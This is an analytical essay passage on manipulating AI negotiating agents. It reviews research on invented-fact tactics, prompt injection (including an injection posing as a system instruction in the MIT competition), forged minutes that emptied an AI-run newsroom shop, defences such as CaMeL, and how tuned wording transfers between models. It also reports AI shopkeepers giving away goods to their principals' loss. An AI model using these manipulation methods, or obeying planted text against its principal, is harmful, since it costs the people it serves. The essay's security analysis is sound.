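Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, aimed for variety in tactics instead of refinement. When these Microsoft researchers asked language models for ways to manipulate a negotiator, the models suggested standard tactics, such as extreme opening prices and appeals to authority. To get stranger tactics, the researchers gave a model about 2,500 Wikipedia articles, one at a time, and asked for tactics inspired by each. Some articles covered relevant subjects, such as negotiation and marketing, but others covered Soviet history, ancient trade routes or the mathematics of neural networks. Each article yielded about 12 tactics, for a total of roughly 30,000.

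Some tactics rely on an invented fact, such as a treaty that caps the price, an emergency that will make the goods worthless or a technical fault that limits what the buyer can pay. In others, the buyer presents the sale as a scene from a drama. These add little or no factual content, so they are closer to pure framing. Huang and colleagues don't give separate results for the two types.

They tested the tactics in a small market for coffee beans. The seller had ten beans that it valued at $4 each, so selling below that price was a loss. The buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8. The two agents had five turns to make offers, accept or walk away. The buyer always ran on GPT-5 and received one of the tactics as its instructions.

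Sellers running on Gemini 2.5 Flash made a loss in 0.2% of games, compared with 0.5% for GPT-5 (GPT-5.1, according to a note in the article) and 17.1% for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. These rates count a sale at $3.90 the same as one at 10 cents, so they don't measure how much the sellers lost. Some of Qwen3-4B's losses were close to total.

GPT-5's 0.5% loss rate is small, but it's probably higher than the model's rate without tactics. GPT-5 played 1,000 games against itself without any tactics, and neither side ever made a loss. If the rate without tactics were also 0.5%, the chance of seeing no losses in 1,000 games would be less than 1%.

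This comparison has the same gap as the profit search, though. A buyer without a tactic may rarely have bid below $4, so lower bids, rather than the stories, could explain some of the difference. Huang and colleagues say that sellers often rejected low prices that came with plain demands or emotional appeals, and accepted the same prices when they came with a whimsical story. That is the right comparison, but the article gives no rates for it.

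### What an average over the pool can hide

As with the lamp offer's 100 wordings, an average loss rate of 0.5% across 30,000 tactics is very weak evidence of how well the best tactic works.

Suppose each tactic is tried once against GPT-5, so a 0.5% loss rate means 150 losses. Those losses could occur if every tactic had a 0.5% chance of working, or if 150 tactics worked every time and the rest never did. The most effective tactic would succeed once in 200 games in the first case and in every game in the second.

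Replaying the 150 successful tactics 20 times each would show whether they succeeded by luck or are reliable. This would take 3,000 games, a tenth of the original number. It would produce about 15 losses if the successes were luck, and 3,000 if every tactic were fully reliable. The result would probably fall in between, with a few tactics working far more often than the rest. Huang and colleagues report only the rate for the whole pool, so their results can't show whether GPT-5 has a serious weakness that a buyer could exploit repeatedly.

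By contrast, Wang and colleagues report how the best opponent performed but not how many other candidates failed. This difference in measurement probably partly explains why GPT-5.2 took losses in about 65% of ultimatum games and GPT-5.1 in 0.5% of coffee games. The games also differ. More importantly, the profit search adapted to the results of each round of play, while Huang and colleagues generated their tactics in advance and did not refine them against the seller.

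The pool does have an advantage over the profit search, which starts from a plain opponent, tests only a few dozen variants, and can easily settle on one kind of trick and miss others. Huang and colleagues measured how much 1,000 conversations repeated each other's phrases. This repetition score fell from 0.85 without the tactics to 0.47 with them. Different phrases don't guarantee different ideas, but a profit search that began with the pool's most successful tactics would have many more starting points.

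### Why strange tactics might work

Huang and colleagues suspect that the tactics succeed because they are unfamiliar. Training data contains many examples of high opening prices, staged concessions and appeals to authority, and safety testers mostly try tricks that would work on humans. The models in the coffee market handled these familiar moves well, sometimes naming the tactic in their reasoning before refusing. Few people would fall for a treaty on coffee prices, so there was less reason to train models to resist one. A model trained to be helpful may then play along with the story.

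The results of the profit search do not fit this account well. In all four games, the finished opponents' tactics included citing invented authorities, which is not an obscure trick. Microsoft's summary of its follow-up research also lists appeals to authority among the methods that worked on agents, along with social proof (claims that others have already agreed), loss aversion and prompt injection.

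Both could be true if agents resist the usual version of a familiar tactic but not every version of it. This is consistent with Liu's finding that a prewritten appeal to authority had no effect. If so, a developer who tests a few examples from a category of manipulation can't assume the agent will resist the rest. To show that strangeness itself matters, however, Huang and colleagues would need to generate as many conventional tactics as whimsical ones and compare the two loss rates at the same prices.

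### Results on newer models

The follow-up, Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), tests GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as buyers. The seller always runs on Gemini 3 Flash and opens with a price above the buyer's limit. Some sellers bargain normally, while others use manipulative tactics. Microsoft's *Generating data* documentation describes two sets of these tactics, one that people scripted by hand and one that a model derived from Wikipedia.

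The published results for purchases don't confirm Huang and colleagues' statement that the follow-up shows a similar pattern of vulnerability on newer models, including GPT-5.4. Buyers got a score from 0, if the seller took all the surplus, to 1, if the buyer did. All four models scored close to 0 even against normal sellers, which left almost no room for manipulation to lower their scores. They did about as badly against manipulative sellers when they chose to keep negotiating. A buyer that pays more than its limit also scores 0, the same as one that pays exactly its limit, so the scores don't show how often manipulation caused a loss.

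The poor scores against normal sellers are surprising, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept about half of the surplus when Miceli-Barone and colleagues had it buy staples from a copy of itself. Both sides named a price at the same time in that experiment, whereas the seller always went first in Microsoft Research's, which may have anchored the negotiation near the buyer's limit. Telling the buyers to fight for the best outcome added only 0.12 to GPT-5.4's score and almost nothing to GPT-4.1's.

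The same models did better at a second task, arranging meetings for a user who preferred some times to others, so the effect of manipulation was easier to see. When the other side used manipulative tactics, the scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash fell substantially, and these models rarely refused to deal with the manipulator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more often. The result shows that a counterparty can still steer fairly new models away from what their principal wants, although the harm here was a bad meeting time rather than a financial loss.

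*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests buyers against sellers that beg, hurl insults or refuse to budge. In one of these set-ups, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort earned a reward close to zero, while a buyer trained specifically to negotiate kept a healthy surplus. The sellers' styles were fixed in advance, as were the tactics in Microsoft Research's experiment, so neither study measures how bad a deal a seller could get GPT-5.4 to accept after a few rounds of the profit search.

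## Where persuasive wording ends and prompt injection begins

*Prompt injection* is text that an agent reads and treats as an instruction, although its principal never gave it. The profit search, which kept whatever earned money, found planted instructions as well as bluffs, invented rules and ordinary haggling. Developers need to tell these tactics apart because they call for different defences. An agent can in principle refuse every order from a counterparty, but it can't bargain without reading the counterparty's offers and letting them affect its decisions.

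### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Most software separates instructions from data. An operating system can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, which stops a stranger's text from running as a program. Databases have a comparable safeguard against SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a name. Prompt injection is named after this attack.

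Language models have no such barrier. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a model processes its instructions and any outside material together, as one stream of tokens (short pieces of text). Developers label the parts and train models to rank them. In the ranking that *On Task, Off Track* (2026) describes, the developer's system instructions take priority over the user's, and the user's take priority over any in third-party content. But models follow this ranking only as far as they have learned to in training, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

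The lamp shop's instructions and a buyer's message therefore reach the agent in the same form. If the buyer adds a sentence in the style of the shop's instructions, the model has to use the labels and context to work out who wrote it. It will usually get this right, but a buyer can keep trying.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that injection still succeeded at high rates against GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 had resisted almost all of it in *Magentic Marketplace*. Different attacks may explain part of the difference. One of the attacks in *PIArena* adapts to the response it gets. If a defence detects the planted text, a second model rewrites the text to be subtler, and if the target ignores it, the second model makes it more commanding.

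### Four kinds of text from a counterparty

Consider a buyer who wants the $60 lamp for $38, which is $2 below the shop's reservation price. The buyer could add four kinds of text to the bid:

| Kind of text | What the buyer writes, in paraphrase | Why the agent might accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True redescription | The bid is well over half the asking price | The bid looks better in these words |
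| False claim about the world | The supplier has cut the lamp's cost to $30 | A sale at $38 would make a profit |
| False claim about the rules of the deal | The marketplace suspends shops that refuse bids above 60% of the asking price | A $2 loss seems better than a suspension |
| Command to the agent | The agent should set aside the shop's instructions and accept | The agent treats the buyer's order as the shop's |

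Only the true redescription is framing in the strict sense. The two false claims change what the agent believes, so even an agent that reasons well can make a bad decision. A bare command gives the agent no reason to think the deal is good, and it works only if the agent treats the buyer's words as having an authority they don't have.

Real attacks often combine several kinds. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used in 2025 to attack ChatGPT as it went through a user's inbox. The email contained instructions to send an employee's details to an outside address. It referred to a meeting the previous week and assured the assistant that it had full authorization for the task. In testing, the attack worked half the time.

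### Would the text work on an agent that never obeys the counterparty?

One way to separate persuasion from injection is to imagine an agent that never obeys the counterparty and always knows which words the counterparty wrote. A command has no effect on this agent. But it might still sell at a loss if a false claim about the supplier's price made it think the sale was profitable, or if the invented marketplace rule made it think it had to sell to keep the shop on the marketplace.

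Rewording an offer truthfully could also work, if the wording changes how the agent judges the same price. The agent would still be pursuing only the shop's goals, but judging offers poorly.

Separating instructions from data can't be a complete defence for an agent that bargains in free text, because the agent has to read an offer to judge it, and whatever it reads can influence its judgement. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues more generally that if a model acts on data, its later outputs must reflect that data, and concludes that separation would stop many injections but probably not all.

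This matters most, according to Geng and colleagues, when an attacker wants a particular answer to the question the user asked. Attackers usually want to divert the model from its task instead, for example by getting it to put a phishing link in a summary. When they want a particular answer, false information is enough and no command is needed, and many defences against injection fail. Haggling is always like this, because the shop asks its agent to accept or refuse bids and the buyer wants it to accept one.

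The imaginary agent can also recognize the buyer's words, which is a lot to assume. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) traces injection to the lack of an enforced boundary between the parts of an agent's context, which can lead a model to mistake an attacker's data for another part of that context. For instance, a forged price notice might pass for one of the shop's own records, even though it gives the agent no instruction.

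### What a published defence leaves open

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose six ways to build agents that resist injection even if the underlying model does not. Their guiding principle is that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design in which the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. In their example, an assistant reads a user's calendar and emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text that an attacker has planted in the calendar can't add a recipient or a new action. They acknowledge that the planted text can still change the body of the email in any way the attacker likes.

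CaMeL, a 2025 system, takes this approach further. The model writes a program based only on the user's request, and a special interpreter stops untrusted data from changing which steps the program takes. Untrusted data can influence the content of the email in this design too.

Another design uses isolated models to look for invoices among a user's files. Each model reads one file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can at most cause a wrong classification of itself, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker could achieve the same thing by supplying a real invoice.

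That reassurance doesn't apply to the lamp shop. If an isolated model read each bid and could answer only "accept" or "refuse", a buyer couldn't extract the shop's data or make the agent do something else. But the buyer could still save money by tricking the model into accepting a bid below $40, the minimum an honest buyer would have to offer.

Applied strictly, the guiding principle would rule out an agent that reads free-text offers and accepts them on its own, because acceptance is a consequential action that the counterparty's offer is meant to be able to trigger.

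One of the six designs does involve a price. A customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to inject an instruction to give a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's message before the chatbot writes its reply. This works because the price comes from a database and doesn't depend on the customer's arguments. A haggling agent, however, has to consider at least the customer's bid.

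OpenAI has come to a similar view from attacks on its own products. Its *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI". Social engineering means getting access or information by manipulating people rather than by breaking into their computers. According to OpenAI, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and filters that sort incoming text into harmless and malicious usually miss the most developed attacks. Such a filter in effect has to detect lies, often without the context it needs.

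OpenAI compares an agent to a customer support worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so its software limits how much the worker can give away. The comparison suits a shop agent well, but it blurs the distinction between commands and factual claims. An agent that could reliably identify who wrote each sentence could ignore all of the counterparty's commands, but it would still have to check each of the counterparty's factual claims.

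### The MIT negotiation competition

Both persuasion and prompt injection appeared in a negotiation competition run by MIT researchers. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then carried out 180,098 negotiations over the price of a table, the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, such as firmness and assertiveness.

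Across all the negotiations, warm agents earned more than cold ones because they reached more deals, and they left their counterparts more satisfied. Dominant agents claimed more value when haggling over prices. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones and dominant agents earned more.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two entries that illustrate the pattern. "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to be ruthless and disregard fairness, and other agents routinely walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible, and it did well on both deals and value. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less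 when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating.

These results don't isolate the effect of friendly wording, because the instructions shaped each agent's offers as well as its tone. A warm agent may have asked for less, which would also produce more deals on worse terms.

An entry called "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection to get the other agent to list the offers it was prepared to make, up to its best and final one. The injected message looked like a system instruction and falsely said that the agent's opponent would not see the answer. Whenever the other agent then proposed something worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss pushed back with a stock question from the negotiation author Chris Voss.

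Inject+Voss was one of the best agents at claiming value. It began with a command and a false claim about the rules of the deal, but then got better terms through ordinary haggling, using information it shouldn't have had.

The tactic left Inject+Voss in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its overall standing in the competition. Each negotiation was a one-off, though, so the victims had no chance to refuse future business. In a real market, a buyer that never meets the same seller twice might not care whether the seller is satisfied.

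Vaccaro and colleagues did not test injection systematically, and a single entry that also used Voss's method can't show how much the injection contributed. The overall winner, "NegoMate", instead worked out its goals and walk-away points before each negotiation and was instructed to hide this analysis from its opponents.

### Shops that customers talked into losses

Customers have also obtained real goods from AI shopkeepers, mostly through pleading and pretexts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. In messages, employees talked it into giving them discount codes, lower prices and free items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also responded to customers' enthusiasm for metal cubes by quoting prices without checking what the cubes cost, and so sold them at a loss.

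Anthropic suspected that training to be a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree. In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic switched to newer models, showed the agent what its stock had cost and told it to research prices before quoting them. After Anthropic added a second agent as a manager, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways halved. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the end of the phase.

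The manager may not deserve much credit, since it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. Anthropic notes that it ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

Pretexts still worked. In a vote on the manager's name, one employee persuaded the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a particular choice. The shopkeeper later announced that a human colleague had been elected the real chief executive, and Anthropic had to step in.

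The *Wall Street Journal* journalists who emptied a similar shop in late 2025 relied more on fabrication. Joanna Stern's account, carried by To Vima, says one reporter used more than 140 messages to convince the AI shopkeeper that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. A colleague later invented a newsroom rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told the shopkeeper it had broken the rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. It cut every price to zero. Around this time the business was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom later returned a PlayStation the shopkeeper had bought.

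The replacement ran on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had an AI manager. At first it refused such requests. The first reporter then produced a forged document stating that the business existed to bring fun to the newsroom, along with fake minutes in which the board suspended the manager's powers and all sales for profit. The manager discussed this with the shopkeeper and accepted it, and everything was free again.

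A defence that only stops an agent from obeying customers might not have worked against the minutes, because they appeared to record a decision by the agent's own principal. A rule that nothing in the customers' chat can change the agent's instructions would have taken away the minutes' authority. But the agent would still have had to ignore what looked like good evidence of its principal's wishes, or ask the principal through a channel that customers couldn't write to.

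Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs, suggested that the agent lost track of its goals as its context filled with conversation. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions ordinary users get. The people involved were also trying to break the shop, so these losses don't show how much a business would lose to normal customers.

### Attacks defined by form or by effect

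Researchers who study prompt injection usually define it by its form. *On Task, Off Track* defines an injection as an attacker's instruction, placed in untrusted content, that is meant to redirect the system. The system may use information from such content for its task, but instructions in the content can't authorize it to depart from that task. By this standard, only the command to the lamp agent is an injection.

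This definition is useful because someone can apply it to a message without knowing what the lamp costs or what the shop would have accepted. It also excludes ordinary bargaining. A buyer who writes "send me your best price" is giving an instruction, but an agent that answers with a price is still doing its job.

However, the definition excludes many of the lies that emptied the newsroom's shop. Attackers can also evade it by rewording a command as a claim, as the email to ChatGPT partly did. Automated defences may rely on unreliable cues to recognize commands. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that they rejected harmless text because of its position, its topic or particular words. A customer who decides to buy two lamps instead of one and asks the shop to ignore an earlier message might set off such a filter.

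The alternative is to define an attack by its effect, so any text from the counterparty that leaves the principal worse off counts, whatever its form. Supporters can point out that a principal who loses $2 on a lamp doesn't care whether a command or a forged notice caused the loss. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends a related approach, with fixed rules that block prohibited actions whether they result from manipulation, a model's mistakes or its own bad objectives.

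Looking at effects also reveals harm that a test of obedience would miss. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a brand in 54% of trials when the text about it was clean, but in only 8% when the text contained an injection. When the model had to state whether each document contained an injection, it found the injection every time and said in 96% of trials that it would judge the products on their merits, yet it recommended the brand in only 4%. The injection failed as an attack but nearly removed the product from consideration, and a competitor who could add text to the brand's page might do that on purpose.

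Defining attacks by their effect can count honest bargaining as an attack. For example, a buyer who would pay $50 for the lamp if pressed might truthfully mention that a shop across town sells it for $44. If the lamp agent matches that price, the shop makes $4 instead of $10, even though the buyer's message contained no lie, trick or command. When two sides haggle only over a price, every dollar that one gains comes from the other, so any successful argument would be an attack. Many of the dominant agents in the MIT competition would count as attackers just for holding firm.

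A narrower version would count only text that leads to a loss-making deal. It would exclude the buyer who mentioned the other shop, because $44 is above the shop's reservation price. But it would also exclude an agent like Inject+Voss if the deal left the victim even a dollar of surplus. And it depends on the reservation price, which the counterparty usually can't see. Someone who bid $38 in good faith would count as an attacker if the agent accepted.

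A third possibility is to remove any commands and false claims from the message, restate the rest plainly and see whether the agent's decision changes. This edit would keep the true statement about the shop across town and remove the invented rule and the forged minutes. If rewording a true statement changed the decision, the test would reveal a weakness in the agent without implying that the buyer had lied. Someone would still have to determine which claims were false, which is the difficulty OpenAI describes with filters.

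Which definition to use also depends on its purpose. A shop can refuse every sale below $40 without accusing anyone, so it can judge a deal by its effect. A marketplace that wants to ban a buyer needs evidence of wrongdoing, such as lying or planting an instruction, and a low price is not enough.

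## Whether wording tested on a copy still works in the live deal

A buyer who finds wording that exploits a copy of the lamp agent can paste it into a live bid. But the buyer may not know the live agent's model version, its instructions from the shop, its earlier conversations or the results its tools have returned.

Any of these could change how well a wording works. Suppose the shop has told its agent to accept discounts of up to 25%. Calling a $45 bid three quarters of the asking price makes it obvious that the bid qualifies. If the shop has instead told the agent to make at least $5 on each lamp, the same phrase doesn't help. A tool that looks up the supplier's price could put $40 next to a $38 bid, which would make the loss easy to see. A model update can reverse an effect, as one did with Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for one row of a product page over the other.

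This is the protective argument at its strongest. Some wordings may still work in the live deal, but the buyer can't tell which.

### How much of a wording's effect carries over

A wording's effect in a particular deal has two parts. The *common part* is its average effect across all the contexts in which the agent might read it. The *context-dependent part* is what this particular context adds or takes away. Only the common part reliably carries over from the copy to the live deal. (The context also has effects of its own. Stricter instructions might raise the lowest bid the agent will accept by $5 under every wording, which would cost the buyer money without changing which wording is best.)

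In the earlier illustration, the lowest bid the agent will accept averages $50 across wordings, with a standard deviation of $5. The best of 100 wordings lowers it by about $12.50 in the context where the buyer tests them. Part of that reduction carries over to every context, and the rest is specific to the test context. On average, each part's share of the reduction equals its share of the variance between wordings. In a new context, the wording therefore lowers the bid by about $10 if 80% of the variance is common to all contexts, but by only about $2.50 if 20% is.

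The buyer can do better by testing each wording in 20 simulated contexts, with different instructions and histories, and choosing the wording with the best average. When 20% of the variance is common to all contexts, the common part has a variance of 5 and the context-dependent part a variance of 20. Averaging over 20 contexts cuts the context-dependent variance to 1. The best average gain is then about $6.10. Five sixths of that gain is common, so the wording gains about $5.10 in the live deal.

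The table adds the chance that a $38 bid succeeds, assuming that both parts follow a bell curve:

| How the buyer picks the wording | Share of variance in common | Gain in testing | Average live gain | Chance that a $38 bid succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | any | none | $0 | 0.8% |
| Best of 100 in one context | 80% | $12.50 | $10.00 | 25% |
| Best of 100 in one context | 20% | $12.50 | $2.50 | 3% |
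| Best of 100 across 20 contexts | 20% | $6.10 | $5.10 | 7% |

Adding more contexts would barely help in the last case. Even a buyer who knew the common part of every wording exactly would gain only about $5.60, because the common parts differ little from one wording to another. The average price would stay above $44, so the buyer would take some of the shop's surplus but rarely push the shop into a loss. The simulated contexts also have to resemble the real one, so testing on twenty sets of generic shop instructions may be little better than testing on one.

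### Gains that are only noise

Random variation in the agent's answers shrinks the buyer's gains in the same way. Suppose the real differences between wordings have a standard deviation of $5, and so does the random error in the buyer's measurement of each one. The best of 100 wordings appears to gain nearly $18, but half of that is luck, so the real gain is just under $9 even in the test context. In a new context, the gain falls to about $7 if 80% of the real variance is common to both contexts, and to less than $2 if only 20% is common.

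Repeating each test in the same context removes the noise but not the dependence on context. Suppose the buyer can run 2,000 tests, or 20 per wording, and 20% of the real variance is common to all contexts. If it runs all 20 in one context, its chosen wording gains just under $2.50 in the live deal. If it runs one in each of 20 contexts, the wording gains a little over $4.60, because the tests then average out the differences between contexts as well as the noise.

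Errors from testing on a different model are harder to average out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that averaging reduces random variation between prompts and between runs, but reduces the effect of a fixed choice, such as the model, only when researchers vary that choice too. If the shop has moved to a new model, the buyer can't learn what changed by querying the old one more.

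### Searching during the deal

A buyer doesn't need a copy if the live agent lets it keep rewording its bid. Each bid then tests a wording against the agent's actual instructions, history and model. Trying ten wordings live and using the best gains $7.70, compared with $5.10 from testing 100 wordings in 20 simulated contexts when 20% of the variance is common to all contexts. A buyer who used the simulated tests to pick the ten most promising wordings, then tried all ten live, could gain between $10 and $11.

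These figures are optimistic. They assume the buyer can learn the agent's limit under each wording, perhaps from its counteroffers, and that the first nine attempts don't affect how the agent reads the tenth. An agent that has just refused nine versions of a low bid may become more suspicious or give in.

Wang and colleagues trained opponents by keeping whatever earned the most money, and those opponents did some of this searching. In the chip-rental game, some offered a low price with a promise to close immediately, asked for the seller's lowest price, and then raised their bids. This approach probably transfers better than a fixed sentence because it can adjust to instructions the buyer has never seen.

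There is some evidence that persistence works on some agents. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, had 15 agents play 1,049 games in which one agent asked another for money. The agent holding the money had $100 and instructions to keep as much as possible, and each side had up to ten turns. In about a quarter of the games where the holder gave nothing on its first turn, it gave money later, and in those games it gave an average of $42. Some holders almost never gave in, however.

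### Transfer between models

No study has measured how much of a wording's effect on negotiating agents is common across contexts and how much depends on the context. *Brittlebench* (2026) does something similar for test questions, dividing the variation in models' results into question difficulty, changes to the prompt, and differences between runs. But its prompt component combines the effects a change has on every question with those it has on only one, so it doesn't separate common effects from context-dependent ones.

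The closest evidence from a negotiation comes from Sadab and colleagues, who estimated how much each side's identity affected the amount given. The identity of the agent holding the money explained 47% of the variance, though much of that came from a few extreme holders. The identity of the agent asking explained 2%, and another 3% came from particular pairings, where an asking agent did unusually well or badly against a specific holder. So roughly 40% of the asking agents' influence (2 of the 5 percentage points) was common to all holders. This figure is rough because both components are small and uncertain, and it compares whole agents, not wordings.

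The same experiment tested one change of appeal, from a single person in need to a group. The requests changed a good deal, but holders gave 19.8% of their money in one case and 22.0% in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The change of appeal therefore had hardly any effect that could carry over from a copy to a live deal, though nobody had searched for the most effective appeal.

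Larger framing effects often shift different models' choices in the same direction. In the voting puzzle that Wang and Zhang gave to 82 models, all 11 model families moved towards the same option. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had five models choose between two software tools, one described neutrally and the other with sales copy. All five favored the tool with sales copy, choosing it in 68% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 95% (DeepSeek-V3) of trials.

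The details transferred less well between models. Superlatives alone led DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini to pick the praised tool in at least 93% of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in only 48%. When both descriptions were neutral, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models usually picked the first tool and Claude usually picked the second. A seller who tuned a listing on GPT-5.4-mini would correctly learn that praise helps, but could choose the wrong words or position for a different model.

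Even wording with no apparent connection to the decision can transfer. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) put irrelevant text, such as a list of animals or a story about a walk, before a question. They measured how thousands of small variations in the text changed a model's answer, then combined the ones that pushed in the same direction. By rephrasing the story, they raised Qwen3-8B's chance of answering "yes" to a moral question from 6% to 99.9%.

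The researchers then tried texts built for one model on 15 others. Most shifted the new models in the same direction as the original, especially within a model family. Animal lists transferred best, followed by some paraphrases and some changes to technical metadata, while patterns of typing errors did not transfer reliably. This is a weak test, because a text passes if it moves a new model slightly in the right direction, even if the model's answer doesn't change.

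These questions also had no clear right answer, and for the commercial models the researchers chose questions on which the model was undecided. A lamp agent that almost always refuses $38 is harder to persuade, because the same push could greatly raise its odds of accepting and still leave a sale very unlikely.

Other experiments measured how much of an effect survives:

- **Product recommendations.** Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, took the last of ten products and added text to its listing until a model recommended it highly. Buying advice written for the target model put the product first in 77% to 82% of searches, compared with 55% to 63% for advice written for GPT-4o. Invented customer reviews fell from between 78% and 84% to between 58% and 68%. Without the added text the product never came first,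 so 71% to 81% of the effect carried over.
- **Rewritten listings.** Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, had seven models rewrite product listings and five models rank them against nine competitors, using 2,000 shopping requests that the rewriters never saw. Claude's rewrites gained an average of 1.12 places when Llama 4 Maverick did the ranking but lost 0.20 when GPT-5 did. GPT-5's rewrites gained places with all five.
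- **Task instructions.** *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) optimized instructions for DeepSeek-V3. On a geometry task, they raised its accuracy by 34.5 percentage points but raised Llama 3.3 70B's by only 3 and GPT-4.1's by 9. In a few other cases, the optimized instructions did worse than the originals.

The recommendation result probably overstates how well framing transfers. Jin and colleagues changed the model but kept the shopper's request and the competing products the same, and their text added claims and made-up experiences. A long review that calls a product the best available is likely to make most models favor it.

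The averages that Bagga and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of how much of the difference between rewriters was common to all five ranking models. An analysis of variance suggests that the common share was about two thirds of the variance. GPT-4o-mini's rewrites did badly with every model, and without them the share falls to just over 40%. Each average covers 2,000 listings, so the averages don't show whether the results depend on the particular product or request. The common share for a single listing and shopper could be much lower.

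### Transfer between tasks and instructions

Most live deals differ from the copy in more than the model, but few experiments change the rest of the context while keeping the persuasion the same. In two that varied the task, the size of the persuasion's effect changed a lot.

Wang added praise to a tool whose stated limit was too low for the job, such as one that returned five search results when the task needed 15. With the praise, GPT-5.4-nano chose the inadequate tool 60 percentage points more often for web search but only 10 points more often for data analysis. When the tool covered the wrong region or language, the model never chose it, with or without praise.

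*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared deliberate frames with ordinary paraphrases on three small models. One frame described one option's immediate consequences and the other option's long-term ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, this frame changed 79% of decisions about which patients to treat first, while a paraphrase changed 42%. In moral dilemmas, the frame changed 11.5% of decisions and a paraphrase changed 15.5%. A counterparty who tested this frame on medical decisions would greatly overestimate its effect on moral ones.

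A different frame, which highlighted the values behind one option, worked more consistently. Averaged over four subject areas, it changed between 36% and 47% of decisions, about twice as many as a paraphrase. Hwang and colleagues designed these frames around the option they wanted to promote, without searching for the most effective wording. This is evidence that some of the effect of wording is general, and that a counterparty could exploit it without much testing. But paraphrases with no persuasive aim also changed about a fifth of decisions, and those changes would be hard to predict in a new context.

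Changing the agent's instructions doesn't always weaken the effect of wording, even when the change seems likely to. Wang told the tool-choosing models that some tools came from commercial partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then chose the tool with sales copy 12 percentage points less often, but the rate for each of the other four models changed by no more than three points.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler also reworded the sentence around their animal lists in 15 ways. With two small models, the rewording shifted the answers overall but seemed to leave the animals' effects unchanged. It isn't clear whether they estimated those effects separately for each new sentence. If they did, the result shows that the effects still added up, but not that each animal's effect stayed the same. Rewording one sentence is also a much smaller change than replacing a guessed set of shop instructions with the real ones.

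The trained opponents of Wang and colleagues stayed profitable in new games, but the target's instructions and private values hadn't changed, so we can't tell from those games whether the opponents would also profit in a different shop. Warnings later added to the instructions protected the targets, but a shop that had never faced these opponents probably wouldn't have such warnings.

### When fragility protects the agent

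The argument that an agent's context protects it is strongest when that context is secret. If a marketplace gives every shop the same agent with the same standard instructions, a buyer can open a shop and copy most of the context. The buyer also knows much of the conversation, because it writes half of it and can often start again. The shop's private instructions and the results from its tools are harder to guess.

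Frequent updates help protect an agent if they arrive faster than the buyer can repeat its tests. In one of Sadab and colleagues' experiments, an agent took 99% of the money from a small model, but only 2% after the researchers retrained that model on examples of refusals. Updates can make an agent weaker, though. When the researchers trained a different model to be persuasive, the share it gave away when it held the money rose from 12% to 84%. At one cent per query, retesting 100 wordings in 20 contexts costs only $20.

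The value of tested wording depends mostly on how many attempts the buyer gets and what the buyer loses if one fails. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $55 for the lamp and can make only one bid, because a refusal ends the deal. An agent that is insensitive to framing and always accepts $50 gives the buyer a certain surplus of $5. Now suppose the agent is sensitive to framing, and the buyer uses the best of 100 wordings from one test context. If 20% of the variance is common across contexts, the buyer's best bid is about $48. It succeeds just over half the time, for an average surplus of $3.80, so the agent's sensitivity makes it less profitable to exploit. If 80% is common, the buyer's best bid is about $43, and the average surplus rises to about $10.

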